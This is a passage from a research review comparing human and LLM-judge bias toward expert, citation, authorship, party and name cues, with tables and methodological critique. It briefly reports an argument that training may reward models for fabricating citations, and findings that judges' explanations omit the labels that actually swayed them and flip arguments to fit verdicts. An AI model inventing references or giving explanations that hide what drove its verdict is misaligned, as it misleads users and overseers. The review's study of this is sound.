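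On a seven-point scale, people rated the scientist's statements 0.64 points higher than the guru's. Most of the models leaned the other way.

| Rater | Scientist minus guru, answering as the person | Scientist minus guru, answering as itself |
|---|---|---|
| People | – | +0.64 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.33 | −1.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.32 | −0.53 |
| GPT-5 | −0.84 | −0.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −0.02 | −1.09 |
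| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.05 | −4.60 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.42 | −3.92 |

Guan then wrote two equally meaningless statements in the vocabulary of physics. This time the scientist was rated higher than the guru in ten of the twelve results, mainly because the guru's ratings fell. The models' ratings seem to have depended on whether the speaker fit the subject, while people trusted the scientist even on spiritual-sounding statements. However, no people rated the physics statements, so their ratings might also have changed with the vocabulary.

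These models' preference ran opposite to the human bias, so they didn't inherit, exceed or avoid it. However, the finding rests on only two statements per set. A model answering as itself saw just four different prompts per set, and repeating them 301 times adds almost no evidence. The statements also had no right answer, and nobody rated them without a label, so the experiment can't show whether the scientist gained credibility or the guru lost it.

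A second rerun in the same paper had more mixed results. People reported how confident they were in a scientific or religious belief, then how confident they would be if a trusted expert called the explanation behind it "a mystery". Their confidence fell by 1.13 points for science and 0.61 for religion. When models played the same people, their confidence fell by 1.01 to 1.58 points for science, similar to or somewhat more than the human drop. For religion, it changed little, ranging from a loss of 0.25 to a gain of 0.09. However, the models were imitating people in this experiment, which is not what an LLM judge does.

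### How strongly expert labels move models

Tests of expert labels on LLMs acting as judges have not included human raters. Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, gave GPT-4o 100 pairs of answers that people had written on Reddit. When a note credited the first answer to "a human expert in the field" and the second to an unknown source, GPT-4o chose the first 62% of the time. When the researchers swapped the notes, this fell to 44%. The difference was 18 percentage points, compared with 7 when the note said only "a human author".

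The swap moves both the expert note and the "unknown source" note. If both matter equally, GPT-4o would favor the expert's answer by about 9 points compared with a pair that had no notes. The "unknown source" note may also have turned some verdicts against the other answer, so the effect may not come entirely from trust in experts. Opposite changes cancel out in the net figure, so more than 18 verdicts may have changed.

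Other experiments measure how expert opinions influence a model's own answers rather than its judging. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) varied both the type and number of sources. They told four models that one, three, five or nine friends, experts or other language models had all given a certain answer to a yes-or-no question. The answer was wrong half the time. When nine sources were wrong about a short text, the models gave the wrong answer 36.5% of the time if the sources were described as experts and 16.0% if they were described as other language models, compared with about 11% without any outside opinion. Friends had about the same influence as other models.

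When one expert and one language model disagreed, most models kept their original answer. They changed it in 7% to 13% of cases, depending on the task, but 81% to 95% of those changes were towards the expert.

*The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) found that authority and majority opinion can reinforce each other. Models read answers from supposed peers, then answered questions that invite common misconceptions. A text classifier estimated how likely each reply was to endorse a falsehood. Authority labels raised the average estimate from 0.26 to 0.40 when all the peers were wrong, but made almost no difference when the peers were right or divided.

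The expert's rank also matters. In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) attached one-line endorsements to exam questions for 11 open models. A small version of DeepSeek-R1 answered 54% of medical questions correctly without an endorsement. Its accuracy fell by 2 points when a first-year medical student endorsed a wrong answer, and by 36 points when a board-certified physician did.

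Trusting a physician more than a first-year student is sensible, but here it led the model to get some questions wrong. Mammen and colleagues add that reasoning models were as easily misled as the others, but their method can't really show this. They measured the probability of each answer choice without letting the models write out their reasoning, which is the main advantage of reasoning models.

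### Citations and human trust

A reader who doesn't check references can't tell a fake one from a real one. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) argues that training may therefore reward models for inventing references, since checking them takes substantial resources and most training and evaluation systems don't do it.

For *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own in March 2024 and rated their trust in its answers from 1 to 10. Each answer came with zero, one or five citations. Some people got citations to web pages that a search engine had found for the answer, while others got random pages from earlier participants' questions.

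Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. After adjusting for age, education and other personal details, the researchers estimated that a relevant citation added 0.39 points. A random citation scored 0.27 points below a relevant one, which is 0.13 points above no citation. By a rough calculation, that 0.13 could be off by at least 0.2 points either way, so the paper's claim that even random citations raise trust is weaker than it sounds.

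The penalty for random citations is doubtful too. A citation appeared only as a number, such as [1], and people saw the web address only if they moved the mouse over it. They did this for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or about 10%. In the other answers, random and relevant citations looked identical. To lower the overall average by 0.27 points, random citations would have had to lower trust by nearly 3 points in the answers where people checked them. But checked answers with random citations averaged 7.55. People who had checked a random citation also didn't trust later answers any less.

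A likelier explanation is that the two groups happened to contain different people. The analysis treats ten ratings from one person as if they came from ten people, which makes chance differences look significant. The same problem weakens the evidence that citations raise trust at all, though that effect is larger and appeared with both one and five citations.

### Citations and models

In *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026) studied how models respond to citations. Their benchmark, AuthorityBench, contains 220,564 prompts about general knowledge, science, law and medicine. Each prompt makes a true or false claim and attributes it to a real or invented publication, giving an author, a journal or similar source, and a year. Another language model used the correct answer to judge whether each reply was a hallucination. Two researchers marked 1,500 of the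 replies to validate this method.

One might expect a fake citation to do the most damage by making a false claim believable. Instead, fake citations led all seven models to make more errors about *true* claims. The increase was 22 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 20 for GPT-5.4 mini, 15 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 10 for Gemma 4 31B and 3 to 4 for the other three. Real citations also raised the error rate on true claims in six of the models. (The paper calls true claims with fake citations the worst condition for every model, but Gemma 3 4B made errors on 24% of these and on 42% of false claims with no citation.)

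Fake citations reduced errors on false claims by 7 to 14 points in Llama, Claude and GPT, but slightly increased them in the two Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini.

Llama, Claude and GPT apparently rejected more true claims and more false ones when a citation was attached. Khurana and colleagues attribute the errors on true claims to "authority pressure", but a model swayed by citations should accept more claims of both kinds. The citations seem more likely to have made these three models less ready to accept a claim. That may have been reasonable, because half of the invented citations came from the wrong field, and even the "real" citations for general knowledge belonged to other subjects. DeepSeek V3.2 made errors on 7% of legal claims when the citation was also legal and on 36% when it came from another field. The prestige of the journal made no consistent difference.

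*Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports a similarly surprising result with models acting as judges. When the researchers added authoritative references to wrong answers, the judges' accuracy rose by 8% on one set of human preferences. The researchers suggest that the references prompted the judges to check more carefully. However, the judges were easier to mislead on questions with factual answers.

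AuthorityBench and the human experiment don't show that citations fool models more than people, because their tasks and measures differ. In the human experiment, people rated their trust in answers to their own questions on a ten-point scale. The answers had numbered links, which people mostly ignored. In AuthorityBench, models read ready-made claims with the source spelled out, and the measure was the share of incorrect replies. A rise of 0.4 points in trust can't be converted into a number of errors. The expert-label tests on judges use a third measure, choices between two answers.

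Together, the studies suggest that citing a source can affect both people and models, whether or not the source supports the claim. They can't show which group it affects more, or whether it moves both in the same direction. To find out, an experiment would have to show both groups the same answers with no reference, with a relevant one and with a fake one, and ask both for the same verdict. The existing joint experiment on source labels, by Nahar and colleagues, labeled text as written by a human or an AI and didn't test expert labels.

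### Judges rarely mention the cue

Developers may not be able to detect label bias by reading a judge's explanations. Marioriyad and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash for a short reason with every verdict. None of the reasons mentioned a label. They cited qualities such as clarity and completeness, even when swapping the labels had changed the verdict.

A low rate of mentions is partly expected, because if a label changes 18 verdicts out of 100, the other 82 explanations need not mention it. A rate of zero is still too low. But the judges also had to give their verdict before their reason, so the explanation could only justify a choice already made. Asking for the reason first might produce more mentions.

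The follow-up study, *The Judge Who Never Admits*, tested six judges with more kinds of labels. The table shows how much swapping the labels changed their choices on factual questions and how often their explanations mentioned the labels.

| Judge | Shift towards the answer dated 2025 over 1950 | Explanations that mention the date |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 points | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 points | 0% |
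| Llama 3.3 70B | 37 points | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37 points | 46% |
| Qwen3 235B | 32 points | 57% |

The sixth judge, Claude 3 Haiku, never mentioned the date either. The judges split the same way on a label that called the author educated or uneducated. Gemma mentioned the label in 58% of explanations and Qwen in 76%, while the other four did so in 7% or fewer. Labels that named a human, a language model or an unknown source almost never came up in any judge's explanations.

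Gemma and Qwen mentioned the labels more often in their explanations but were no less biased. They mentioned labels much less often when judging short stories. Qwen's choices between stories shifted by 74 points towards the author labeled as educated, but only 13% of its explanations mentioned education.

Mentioning a label in an explanation doesn't prove that it influenced the choice either. Qwen mentioned labels for the author's ethnicity in 46% of its explanations of factual answers, but swapping the labels moved its choices by only 3 points. Developers therefore have to swap the labels and compare the verdicts, because they can't rely on explanations to find a bias or rule one out.

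Nobody has shown that people would be more candid than LLM judges about what influenced their verdicts. Neither CoBBLEr nor the citation experiment asked its human raters to explain their verdicts, so there is no human rate to compare with how often LLM judges fail to mention these influences. Researchers could measure one by showing crowd workers the same labels and asking for a one-sentence reason.

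## Human and AI authorship

Labeling a text as human-written or AI-written can change the verdict on it. The wording, layout and tone of AI-written text can also change the verdict, even without a label. These two effects can oppose each other, because LLM judges mark down text labeled as AI-written but often prefer AI-written text when nothing identifies the author.

### Thirty versions of a bus ride

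In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) used the same material to test how labels affect people and models. They took the material from *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book in which the French writer Raymond Queneau tells one dull story in 99 ways. A man on a crowded bus quarrels with another passenger, and two hours later a friend advises him to add a button to his coat. The researchers chose 30 styles from Barbara Wright's English translation, including Cockney, a sonnet, science fiction and a version without the letter "e". They gave GPT-4 the plainest version and a one-line instruction for each style.

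Each of the 30 pairs had one passage by Queneau and one by GPT-4. Raters read a short description of the style and chose the passage that matched it better. Some saw no author labels. Others saw either true labels ("Human-written, by Queneau" and "AI-generated, written by GPT-4", in the models' version) or reversed ones.

The 556 people, recruited through Prolific, each judged five pairs under only one kind of labeling. Thirteen models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek R1, judged every pair three times under each kind of labeling.

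| Labels | People choosing GPT-4's passage | Change from no labels | Models choosing GPT-4's passage | Change from no labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | – | 49.4% | – |
| True | 47.8% | −7.5 points | 29.8% | −19.6 points |
| Reversed | 61.5% | +6.2 points | 64.1% | +14.7 points |

The cue effect is the difference between the last two rows:

people: 61.5 − 47.8 = 13.7 points

models: 64.1 − 29.8 = 34.3 points

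On this material, the models' bias is 2.5 times as large as the human bias. The odds ratio is also higher for models (4.21) than for people (1.75). Haverals and Martin tested the difference between the two effects directly and found it significant.

Careless human readers could not have produced a gap this large, since the models were inconsistent too. When a model repeated a comparison, it made the same choice about 78% of the time, close to the 77% that Clayton and colleagues measured in people. If the people in this experiment were about as consistent, correcting for inconsistency would raise both effects by about a third and leave their ratio unchanged. Carelessness would explain the whole gap only if people repeated their choices just 54% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. People choosing that randomly would not have agreed as strongly as these did on the story told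 with hesitation, where 29 of the 30 who saw no labels chose Queneau's passage.

### The advantage of a famous name

The original labels contrasted a celebrated writer with a software product. A rater asked which passage better captures one of Queneau's exercises has some reason to trust Queneau, so part of the effect may not be bias against AI. The researchers therefore repeated the models' part of the experiment with other labels.

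| Labels | GPT-4's passage chosen with true labels | With reversed labels | Cue effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 points |
| "Written by an award-winning AI" or "written by a human" | 41.0% | 60.6% | 19.6 points |
| "AI-authored" or "Human-authored" | 39.6% | 62.7% | 23.1 points |
| The same neutral labels, with random variation in the replies turned off | 37.4% | 61.2% | 23.8 points |

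These effects are 31% to 43% smaller than the original, though Haverals and Martin describe them as comparable in size. Queneau's name, or something else in the first wording, probably increased the original effect considerably. Most of the effect remained, however, when the labels gave no reason to prefer either passage other than whether a human or an AI had written it.

The human raters never saw the neutral labels. If those labels had reduced their bias in the same proportion as the models', it would have been about 9 points, and the models would still be 2.5 times as biased. If the labels had not reduced the raters' bias at all, the models' bias would be 1.7 times as large (23.1 points against 13.7). The wording on the raters' screens also differed slightly from that in the models' prompts, which makes the exact ratio a little less certain.

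### One book, thirteen models

The models gave 3,488 verdicts, but many of these are repeats, and all of them concern the same 30 pairs. It is therefore more cautious to count each style as a single observation. On that basis, the models' cue effect is still larger than the human one, by an average of 20.6 points, with a 95% interval from about 14 to 27. The models' effect was larger in 26 of the 30 styles.

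The researchers also left out each style in turn, and the models' effect, measured by Cohen's h, stayed between 2.3 and 2.7 times the human one. Cohen's h compares two percentages and, like the odds ratio, gives more weight to changes near 0% or 100%. No single style drives the result, but other books or tasks might not produce the same ratio. All the human passages come from one author and one translator. There is also no agreed way to decide which of two passages sounds more Cockney, so raters may rely on a label more than they would when judging an explanation of thunder.

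The size of the effect varied greatly with the style. The models chose GPT-4's Cockney passage 59% of the time without labels, 23% with true labels and 90% with reversed labels. But without labels, they never chose GPT-4's hesitant passage, and reversing the labels made almost no difference.

The version without the letter "e" is the best test of whether a label can lead judges to excuse a mistake, because anyone can check whether a passage follows the rule. Queneau's passage in Wright's translation follows it, while GPT-4's breaks it nine times. Models chose the faulty passage 29% of the time when the label credited an AI and 64% when it credited a human. For people, the figures were 39% and 18%. Haverals and Martin take the human result as a sign that people held to the rule regardless of the label. Only about 30 people judged the pair under each labeling, so the drop among people could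 be due to chance, but a true rise among them as large as the models' 35 points is very unlikely.

All 13 models favored the passage labeled as human. GPT-3.5 Turbo had by far the largest effect, with a Cohen's h of 1.50, compared with 0.28 for people. The other twelve averaged 0.67. Llama 4 Maverick had the smallest effect, at 0.40, but each model gave only about 90 verdicts per kind of labeling, so its true effect could easily be as low as the human one. The evidence that models in general are more biased than people is therefore much stronger than the evidence that every one of the 13 is. None of the models is newer than mid-2025.

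### Fourteen writers instead of one

GPT-4 had written all the AI passages, so the models might have been reacting to something peculiar to its style. In a second study, Haverals and Martin had 14 models (the original 13 and GPT-4) each write all 30 versions and judge all the models' versions against Queneau's. There were no human raters. The judges chose the AI passage 54.5% of the time without labels, 39.9% with true labels and 65.7% with reversed ones, a cue effect of 25.8 points. The effect therefore doesn't depend on GPT-4's writing, although the human passages were the same 30 as before.

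Each model judged the same pairs under both true and reversed labels, and 32.5% of the verdicts changed between the two. Since the net shift was 25.8 points, about 29% of the verdicts must have moved towards the passage labeled as human and about 3% away from it. Few changes therefore cancelled out in the net figure.

The reasons the models gave for their choices also changed with the labels. Claude Sonnet 4 compared two science fiction passages, and Queneau's contained invented words such as "astrohelicoptering". The model praised these words as evidence of a new world when the labels were true, but called them "excessive" when the labels were reversed. Gemini 2.5 Flash credited a four-line AI poem, labeled as human, with following the 5-7-5 syllable pattern of a haiku, which only Queneau's poem followed.

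To find out how common this was, the researchers had three language models code 5,846 pairs of explanations without seeing the author labels. Two people coded a sample of 98 pairs as a check. The table shows how often an argument that appeared in both explanations switched from supporting one passage to supporting the other.

| Argument | Share that switched sides |
|---|---|
| Word choice and spelling | 31.4% |
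| Following a formal rule | 30.1% |
| Fit with the genre | 28.6% |
| Natural or forced voice | 25.4% |
| Originality | 13.1% |
| Clarity | 9.0% |

When a verdict changed, at least one argument switched sides 96% of the time, compared with about 1% when the verdict stayed the same. Between 85% and 97% of these switches, depending on the argument, favored the passage labeled as human. As in the tests of expert labels, the models had to give the verdict before the explanation, and each explanation would read as plausible literary criticism on its own.

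The researchers did not ask people for their reasons, so it is unclear whether people would reverse them as readily. People took longer to decide without labels (116 seconds versus about 90), which suggests that some used the label as a shortcut.

### AI prose without a label

In *AI–AI bias* (2025), Laurito, Davis and colleagues studied unlabeled text. They collected human-written descriptions of 109 products from a shopping site, the abstracts of 100 scientific papers, and plot summaries of 250 films. Five models then wrote their own versions: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B. For products, the models worked from the title and a list of features that GPT-4 had extracted from the human description; for papers, from the full text without the abstract; and for films, from only the title and year.

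The same five models acted as judges. They received the human and AI versions side by side, in both orders, and had to recommend a product, choose a paper for a literature review or pick a film to buy. The prompts concerned the item, not the writing. Both versions described the same item, so a preference had to come from how each text presented it.

| Items | People choosing GPT-4's text | Models choosing GPT-4's text | People choosing GPT-3.5's text | Models choosing GPT-3.5's text |
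|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 36% | 89% | 29% | 66% |
| Papers | 61% | 78% | 49% | 60% |
| Films | 58% | 70% | 57% | 56% |

The gap between models and people was largest for products. Individual models chose GPT-4's descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, while people usually preferred the human-written ones. For papers and films, people also leaned towards GPT-4's text, but less than the models did. For GPT-3.5's film summaries, there was almost no gap.

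Unlike altered pairs, the two texts here differ in many ways at once. The AI version might be better, and people's choices are the only check on that. In the 2024 preprint *AI AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues reason that if AI prose gave real evidence of quality, people should respond to it too, so they count only the models' preference beyond people's as bias. That is a sensible starting point, but people can miss things. Laurito and colleagues concede that models might conceivably be "superhuman" shoppers, although they think a bias is more likely.

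The human sample is the weakest part of the study. It consisted of 13 research assistants hired through an online job board, six for each kind of item. The researchers call it preliminary. Six people with unusual tastes could explain the 12-point gap on films, and perhaps the 17-point gap on papers, but the 53-point gap on products is much harder to explain this way.

People could also say that they had no preference. The preprint's total includes these answers, so people chose GPT-3.5's product descriptions 94 times out of 322, or 29%. Without the 42 ties, this would be 34%. If the published figures also include ties, they make people look slightly more hostile to AI text than they were. The models' figures, by contrast, leave out replies without a clear choice.

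Another flaw makes the models look less biased than they were. Some often chose whichever text came first. For example, Llama chose the first product 73% of the time. Showing each pair in both orders stops this habit from favoring either author, but it still pulls the result towards 50%. Laurito and colleagues give the example of a model that picks the first text automatically in 80% of comparisons and prefers AI text in 90% of the rest:

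0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90% = 58%

A strong preference would then look like a weak one.

The journal later published a letter from Yu about the finding's broader implications for decision-making systems, and a reply from Laurito and colleagues about the datasets, the human judges and future ways to evaluate the bias.

### Do models prefer their own writing?

A model that prefers AI text might be favoring AI prose in general or only its own. Žatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, used the public data from the published study to separate the two. Five writers and five judges make 25 combinations, and in five of them a model judges its own text. The extra preference for its own text, or own-model premium, is:

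premium = average share choosing the AI text in these 5 combinations − average share in the other 20

For products, this difference is 1.3 points (78.8% − 77.5%). It is −1.0 points for papers, 5.4 for films, and 1.9 for all three together, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6.

Žatuchin tested the premium by shuffling which judge was matched with which writer. Five judges can be matched with five writers in 120 ways, and only one of these pairs every model with itself. If models favored their own text, that arrangement should give an unusually large premium. Seventeen of the 120 arrangements gave a premium at least as large, so the p-value is 17/120, or 0.14.

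An ordinary regression on the 21,828 individual choices gives the opposite answer. Its z-score for the premium is 3.9, which chance alone would produce about once in 10,000 tries. But this regression assumes that the combinations differ only through random error in single choices, and their results varied about four times as much as that would predict. For example, when GPT-3.5 judged GPT-4's film summaries, it chose them 54% of the time in one run, 66% in another and 70% in a third, as its unusable replies rose from 22 to 142. Whatever caused this shifted hundreds of choices together, so the choices were not independent. Žatuchin calculates that adding models would help far more than adding choices.

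The shuffling test had a 97% chance of detecting a 5-point premium but could easily have missed one of 2 or 3 points. Even a 4-point premium would be small compared with the gaps of 41 to 59 points between individual models and people on GPT-4's product descriptions. Žatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and discloses this as a competing interest, but anyone can repeat the calculation from the public counts.

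Results differ on other tasks. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) studied models that screen résumés. According to a summary by the University of Maryland's Smith School (2026), their work shows that models may prefer résumés they wrote themselves. Žatuchin reviews a study in which Yang and colleagues tested 20 judges on answers of equal quality; eight favored their own answers and nine marked them down.

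A company can avoid self-preference by choosing a judge other than the model that wrote the text, but this won't remove a preference for AI prose that all the models share.

### How both results can be true

A model can rate a passage lower simply because it is labeled "AI-generated." Without the label, it would have to recognize that an AI wrote the text before it could penalize it for that. Models may not be good at this, as Žatuchin cites two studies that found they could not consistently recognize even their own writing. They can still favor AI prose for other features, such as length, tidy layout or correct grammar, which many judges favored in earlier experiments. Laurito and colleagues did not test which features were responsible, and they mention limiting length only for the abstracts.

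The label and the prose can therefore work against each other in the same verdict. Suppose true labels affected product choices as strongly as they affected the bus stories. There, they cut the models' odds of choosing the AI text from 0.98 to 0.42, so they multiplied the odds by about 0.43. Without labels, models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 89% of the time, which is odds of 8.1:

8.1 × 0.43 = 3.5, or 78%

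A judge with the full prejudice against the label would still choose the AI description in more than three quarters of the pairs. Nobody has put author labels on these products, so the true figure could be quite different, but the arithmetic shows there is no contradiction.

The preference for unlabeled AI prose also depends heavily on the task. Without labels, models chose GPT-4's text 89% of the time for products but only 49% for Queneau's exercises. People chose it 36% of the time for products and 55% for the exercises, so models do not always prefer AI prose more than people do. Queneau is harder to outwrite than a seller on a shopping site, and choosing a product is a different task from matching a style. GPT-4's literary passages were also no longer than Queneau's on average, so judges that favor length had little reason to prefer them.

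The sizes of the two effects can't be compared either. The 34-point label effect comes from models alone and measures how much the same judges changed their choices when only the labels changed. The 53-point product effect is the difference between how often models and people chose the AI text. It depends partly on the choices of only six people and includes the effect of every difference between the two descriptions.

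Developers can easily prevent bias from author labels by removing the labels before a model judges a text. The shared preference for AI prose is harder to remove because it comes from the text itself. A partial remedy is to rewrite both answers in the same style before judging them. Žatuchin reports that Chen and colleagues found this reduced judges' preference for their own answers by a third to a half, but this differs from the shared preference for AI prose.

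## Political party, race, gender and institutional prestige

Some labels identify the person behind a text by party, race, gender, university or country. Bias about these labels can keep someone from getting a job or a fair grade. Few studies give people and models the same altered material, so their responses to these labels are hard to compare.

| Cue | Human raters | What the models judged | Design |
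|---|---|---|---|
| Party name on a political statement | Ten coders | The same statements | Rerun |
| Black or white name on a job application | Large US employers | New applications built by a similar method | Separate studies |
| Essay writer's gender or first language | Trained essay raters | The same essays | Same material, but nothing altered |
| Author's university | Reviewers at an economics journal | Other papers | Separate studies |
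| Author's nationality | None | Statements on controversial topics | Models only |
| Sympathetic defendant | 31 federal judges | The same case | Rerun |

None of these is a joint experiment, so the two reruns allow the closest comparisons.

### Party names on immigration statements

The human experiment, *The Impact of Party Cues on Manual Coding of Political Texts*, used the names of four Austrian parties: the Greens on the left, the center-left Social Democrats, the center-right People's Party and the far-right Freedom Party. For example, "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy" might begin with "We Greens" instead of "We". Ten coders each marked 200 statements as positive, negative or neutral about immigration.

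In *LLMs as annotators*, Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2025) reran the experiment with the same statements and instructions on GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B, all models from 2023 and 2024. Each human coder had seen a statement only once, with one label or none, whereas each model received every statement in all five versions, in separate requests. The researchers repeated the whole task ten times with each model and used its most frequent answer.

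The table shows how far each party name moved the verdicts, measured by the coefficients of an ordered logistic regression. Positive coefficients are shifts towards "positive about immigration". The standard errors are 0.20 for people and 0.15 to 0.17 for models.

| Party name | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Greens | +1.06 | +2.19 |
| Social Democrats | 0.00 | +1.03 |
| People's Party | −0.09 | −0.37 |
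| Freedom Party | −0.80 | −2.77 |

(The abstract of the human study gives the opposite direction for the Freedom Party. This must be a slip, since the data show a clear negative effect.)

Vallejo Vera and Driggers conclude that people reacted only to the two parties at the extremes, while models reacted to all four. The contrast is convincing for the Social Democrats, where the gap between people and models is 1.03 with a standard error of about 0.25. For the People's Party the gap is 0.28 with the same standard error, so it could easily be due to chance, even though the effect is statistically significant for models and not for people.

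### Do the models react more strongly?

The models' coefficients for the Greens and the Freedom Party are 2 to 3.5 times as large as the human ones, but this doesn't mean the models reacted that much more strongly.

An ordered logistic regression assumes that raters place each statement on a hidden scale from hostile to friendly towards immigration. Two cut points divide the scale into negative, neutral and positive. A party name shifts the statement along the scale, and random noise shifts it a little more. The hidden scale has no natural unit, so the regression measures everything relative to the noise:

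coefficient = shift caused by the label / size of the noise

Suppose the Greens' name shifts a statement by 2 units for both people and a model. If the noise is 2 units for people and 0.5 for the model, the coefficients are 1 and 4. The model seems four times as biased, although the name shifted both equally. Noise probably did differ here. The two Llama models gave almost identical answers in all ten runs, while the human data came from ten coders who may have understood the task differently.

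Noise also explains why the rerun has two very different estimates for the Greens' name. According to the published version, it raised the share of positive codings by 13.9 percentage points. The earlier preprint, *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, also gives 45.6 points and compares this with 22 points for people. Both model figures come from the same verdicts, and the published coefficients reproduce them with this formula:

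share coded positive = 1 / (1 + e^(upper cut point − label coefficient))

| Regression | Upper cut point | Greens coefficient | Without a label | With the Greens' name | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores which statement it is | 0.33 | 0.56 | 41.8% | 55.7% | 13.9 points |
| Allows for each statement's own leaning | 1.78 | 2.19 | 14.4% | 60.1% | About 46 points |

The first regression treats the differences between statements as noise, so its coefficient is a quarter as large as the second's. Its 13.9 points are the average change over all 200 statements. The second regression describes a statement in the middle of the scale, which models would usually code as neutral without a party label. A party name can easily change how models code such a statement, but it has little effect on one that is already clearly friendly or hostile.

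The human figure of 22 points comes from the second kind of regression. Comparing it with 13.9 would make people look more biased than models, but 22 is for a borderline statement and 13.9 is for an average one. Comparing it with 45.6, which is also for a borderline statement, is fairer but still imperfect, because the same shift changes more verdicts on such a statement when the rater is less noisy.

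One way to remove the noise is to divide each coefficient by the distance between the two cut points, which is the width of the neutral zone. The regression measures both in the same noise units, so the units cancel:

relative effect = label coefficient / (upper cut point − lower cut point)

The neutral zone is 3.22 units wide for people and 4.17 for models.

| Party name | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
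| Greens | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| Social Democrats | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| People's Party | −0.03 | −0.09 |
| Freedom Party | −0.25 | −0.66 |

The regression that ignores the statements gives the models values within 0.02 of these, even though its coefficients are much smaller. On this measure, models reacted about 1.6 times as strongly as people to the Greens and 2.7 times as strongly to the Freedom Party. The calculation assumes that "neutral" means the same thing for people and models, which is doubtful, since GPT-4o chose that answer most often and GPT-3.5 Turbo least often. The models were probably more biased than people, but how much more is uncertain.

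The four models also differed from each other. The Greens' name affected both Llama models' codings more than it affected people's. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o were 27 and 25 points more likely than people to code a statement with the Freedom Party's name as negative. But these two models also coded unlabeled statements more negatively than people did, so the name does not account for the whole gap.

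### Whether coders should use the party name

Vallejo Vera and Driggers give the example "We should take care of the situation with the immigrants." This could be a promise of help or a threat, and knowing which party said it would help a reader decide. The human coders seem to have used party names this way, mostly when a statement was ambiguous.

GPT-4o reacted to party names more mechanically than the human coders did. Adding the Social Democrats' name to statements it had coded as neutral changed its verdict to positive 18% of the time and never to negative. Human verdicts on such statements shifted to positive and negative about equally often, which looks more like ordinary disagreement between coders than a reaction to the name.

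Political scientists code manifestos to find out where parties stand. A coder who fills gaps by guessing from a party's reputation can spoil the results, even if the guess is sensible. The results will partly repeat what people already believed, and a party that softens its policy may seem not to have changed.

The party names still influenced the models when the researchers told them to ignore the party. Their lean towards positive codings for the Greens and Social Democrats was slightly larger with that instruction than without it. The human coders did not receive the instruction, so it is unclear whether they could have followed it.

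The bias also depended on the topic. When the researchers added party names to 200 statements from parliamentary debates and press releases, most of them about less divisive issues, it made no difference which party they named. The models therefore seem to have reacted to what they had learned about each party's views on immigration. A researcher can avoid the problem by deleting party names before coding starts.

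### Names on job applications

Economists measure hiring discrimination by sending employers fictitious applications that differ only in the applicant's name. Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies. According to *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), the companies called back applicants with distinctively white names 1.6 percentage points more often than those with distinctively Black names. Gao, Jiang and Yan adapted the method to test fourteen models.

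Gao and colleagues wrote pairs of profiles with the same education, work history, age and gender, and gave one profile in each pair a Black name and the other a white name. They matched four pairs to each of 6,006 real job advertisements. Each model saw one profile at a time and answered only "yes" or "no" to whether the candidate should get a phone interview. They tested gender the same way with thirteen of the models.

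In the table, positive gaps favor white or male names and negative gaps favor Black or female names. An asterisk marks a gap whose 95% interval includes zero.

| Model | "Yes" answers in the race test | White minus Black, in points | Male minus female, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 91% | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | −0.35* | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o mini | 48% | −0.61 | −1.85 |
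| Llama 3.1 8B | 42% | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | −0.70 | −0.41 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52% | −0.16* | −0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40% | −0.37 | −0.03* |
| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | −0.16* | −0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44% | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 58% | −0.40 | Not tested |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 49% | −1.04 | −0.63 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 78% | −0.14* | +0.11* |
| Gemma 4 31B | 53% | −0.67 | −0.18 |
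| GLM-5.1 | 65% | −1.60 | −0.67 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2023, favored white names, as employers did. Of the other thirteen models, nine showed the opposite bias and four showed no clear gap. Two of the nine gaps, those for Gemini and Grok, are small enough that they might be due to chance, given how many tests were run.

The models' gender gaps follow a similar pattern. Ten of the thirteen models favored women, but Gao and colleagues give no employer figure for gender, so their results don't show that this is the reverse of what employers do.

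Most of the race gaps are also small. With bounds of −1 and +1 point, nine of the fourteen models count as unbiased, because their whole interval lies within the bounds. Five of those nine still have a statistically significant lean towards Black names. The clear exceptions are GPT-3.5 Turbo in one direction and Llama 3.1 8B and GLM-5.1 in the other. The results for DeepSeek and Qwen are inconclusive, because their intervals include −1.

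Gao and colleagues point out that GPT-3.5 Turbo's gap of 2.12 points exceeds the employers' 1.6. But the model output "yes" for 91% of applicants, and employers are far choosier. In a 2004 experiment that the paper also cites, employers called back about 6.5% of applicants with Black names and 9.7% of those with white names. The model was less biased than those employers by both measures, since their gap was about 3.2 points and their odds ratio about 1.5, compared with 2.12 points and 1.3 for the model.

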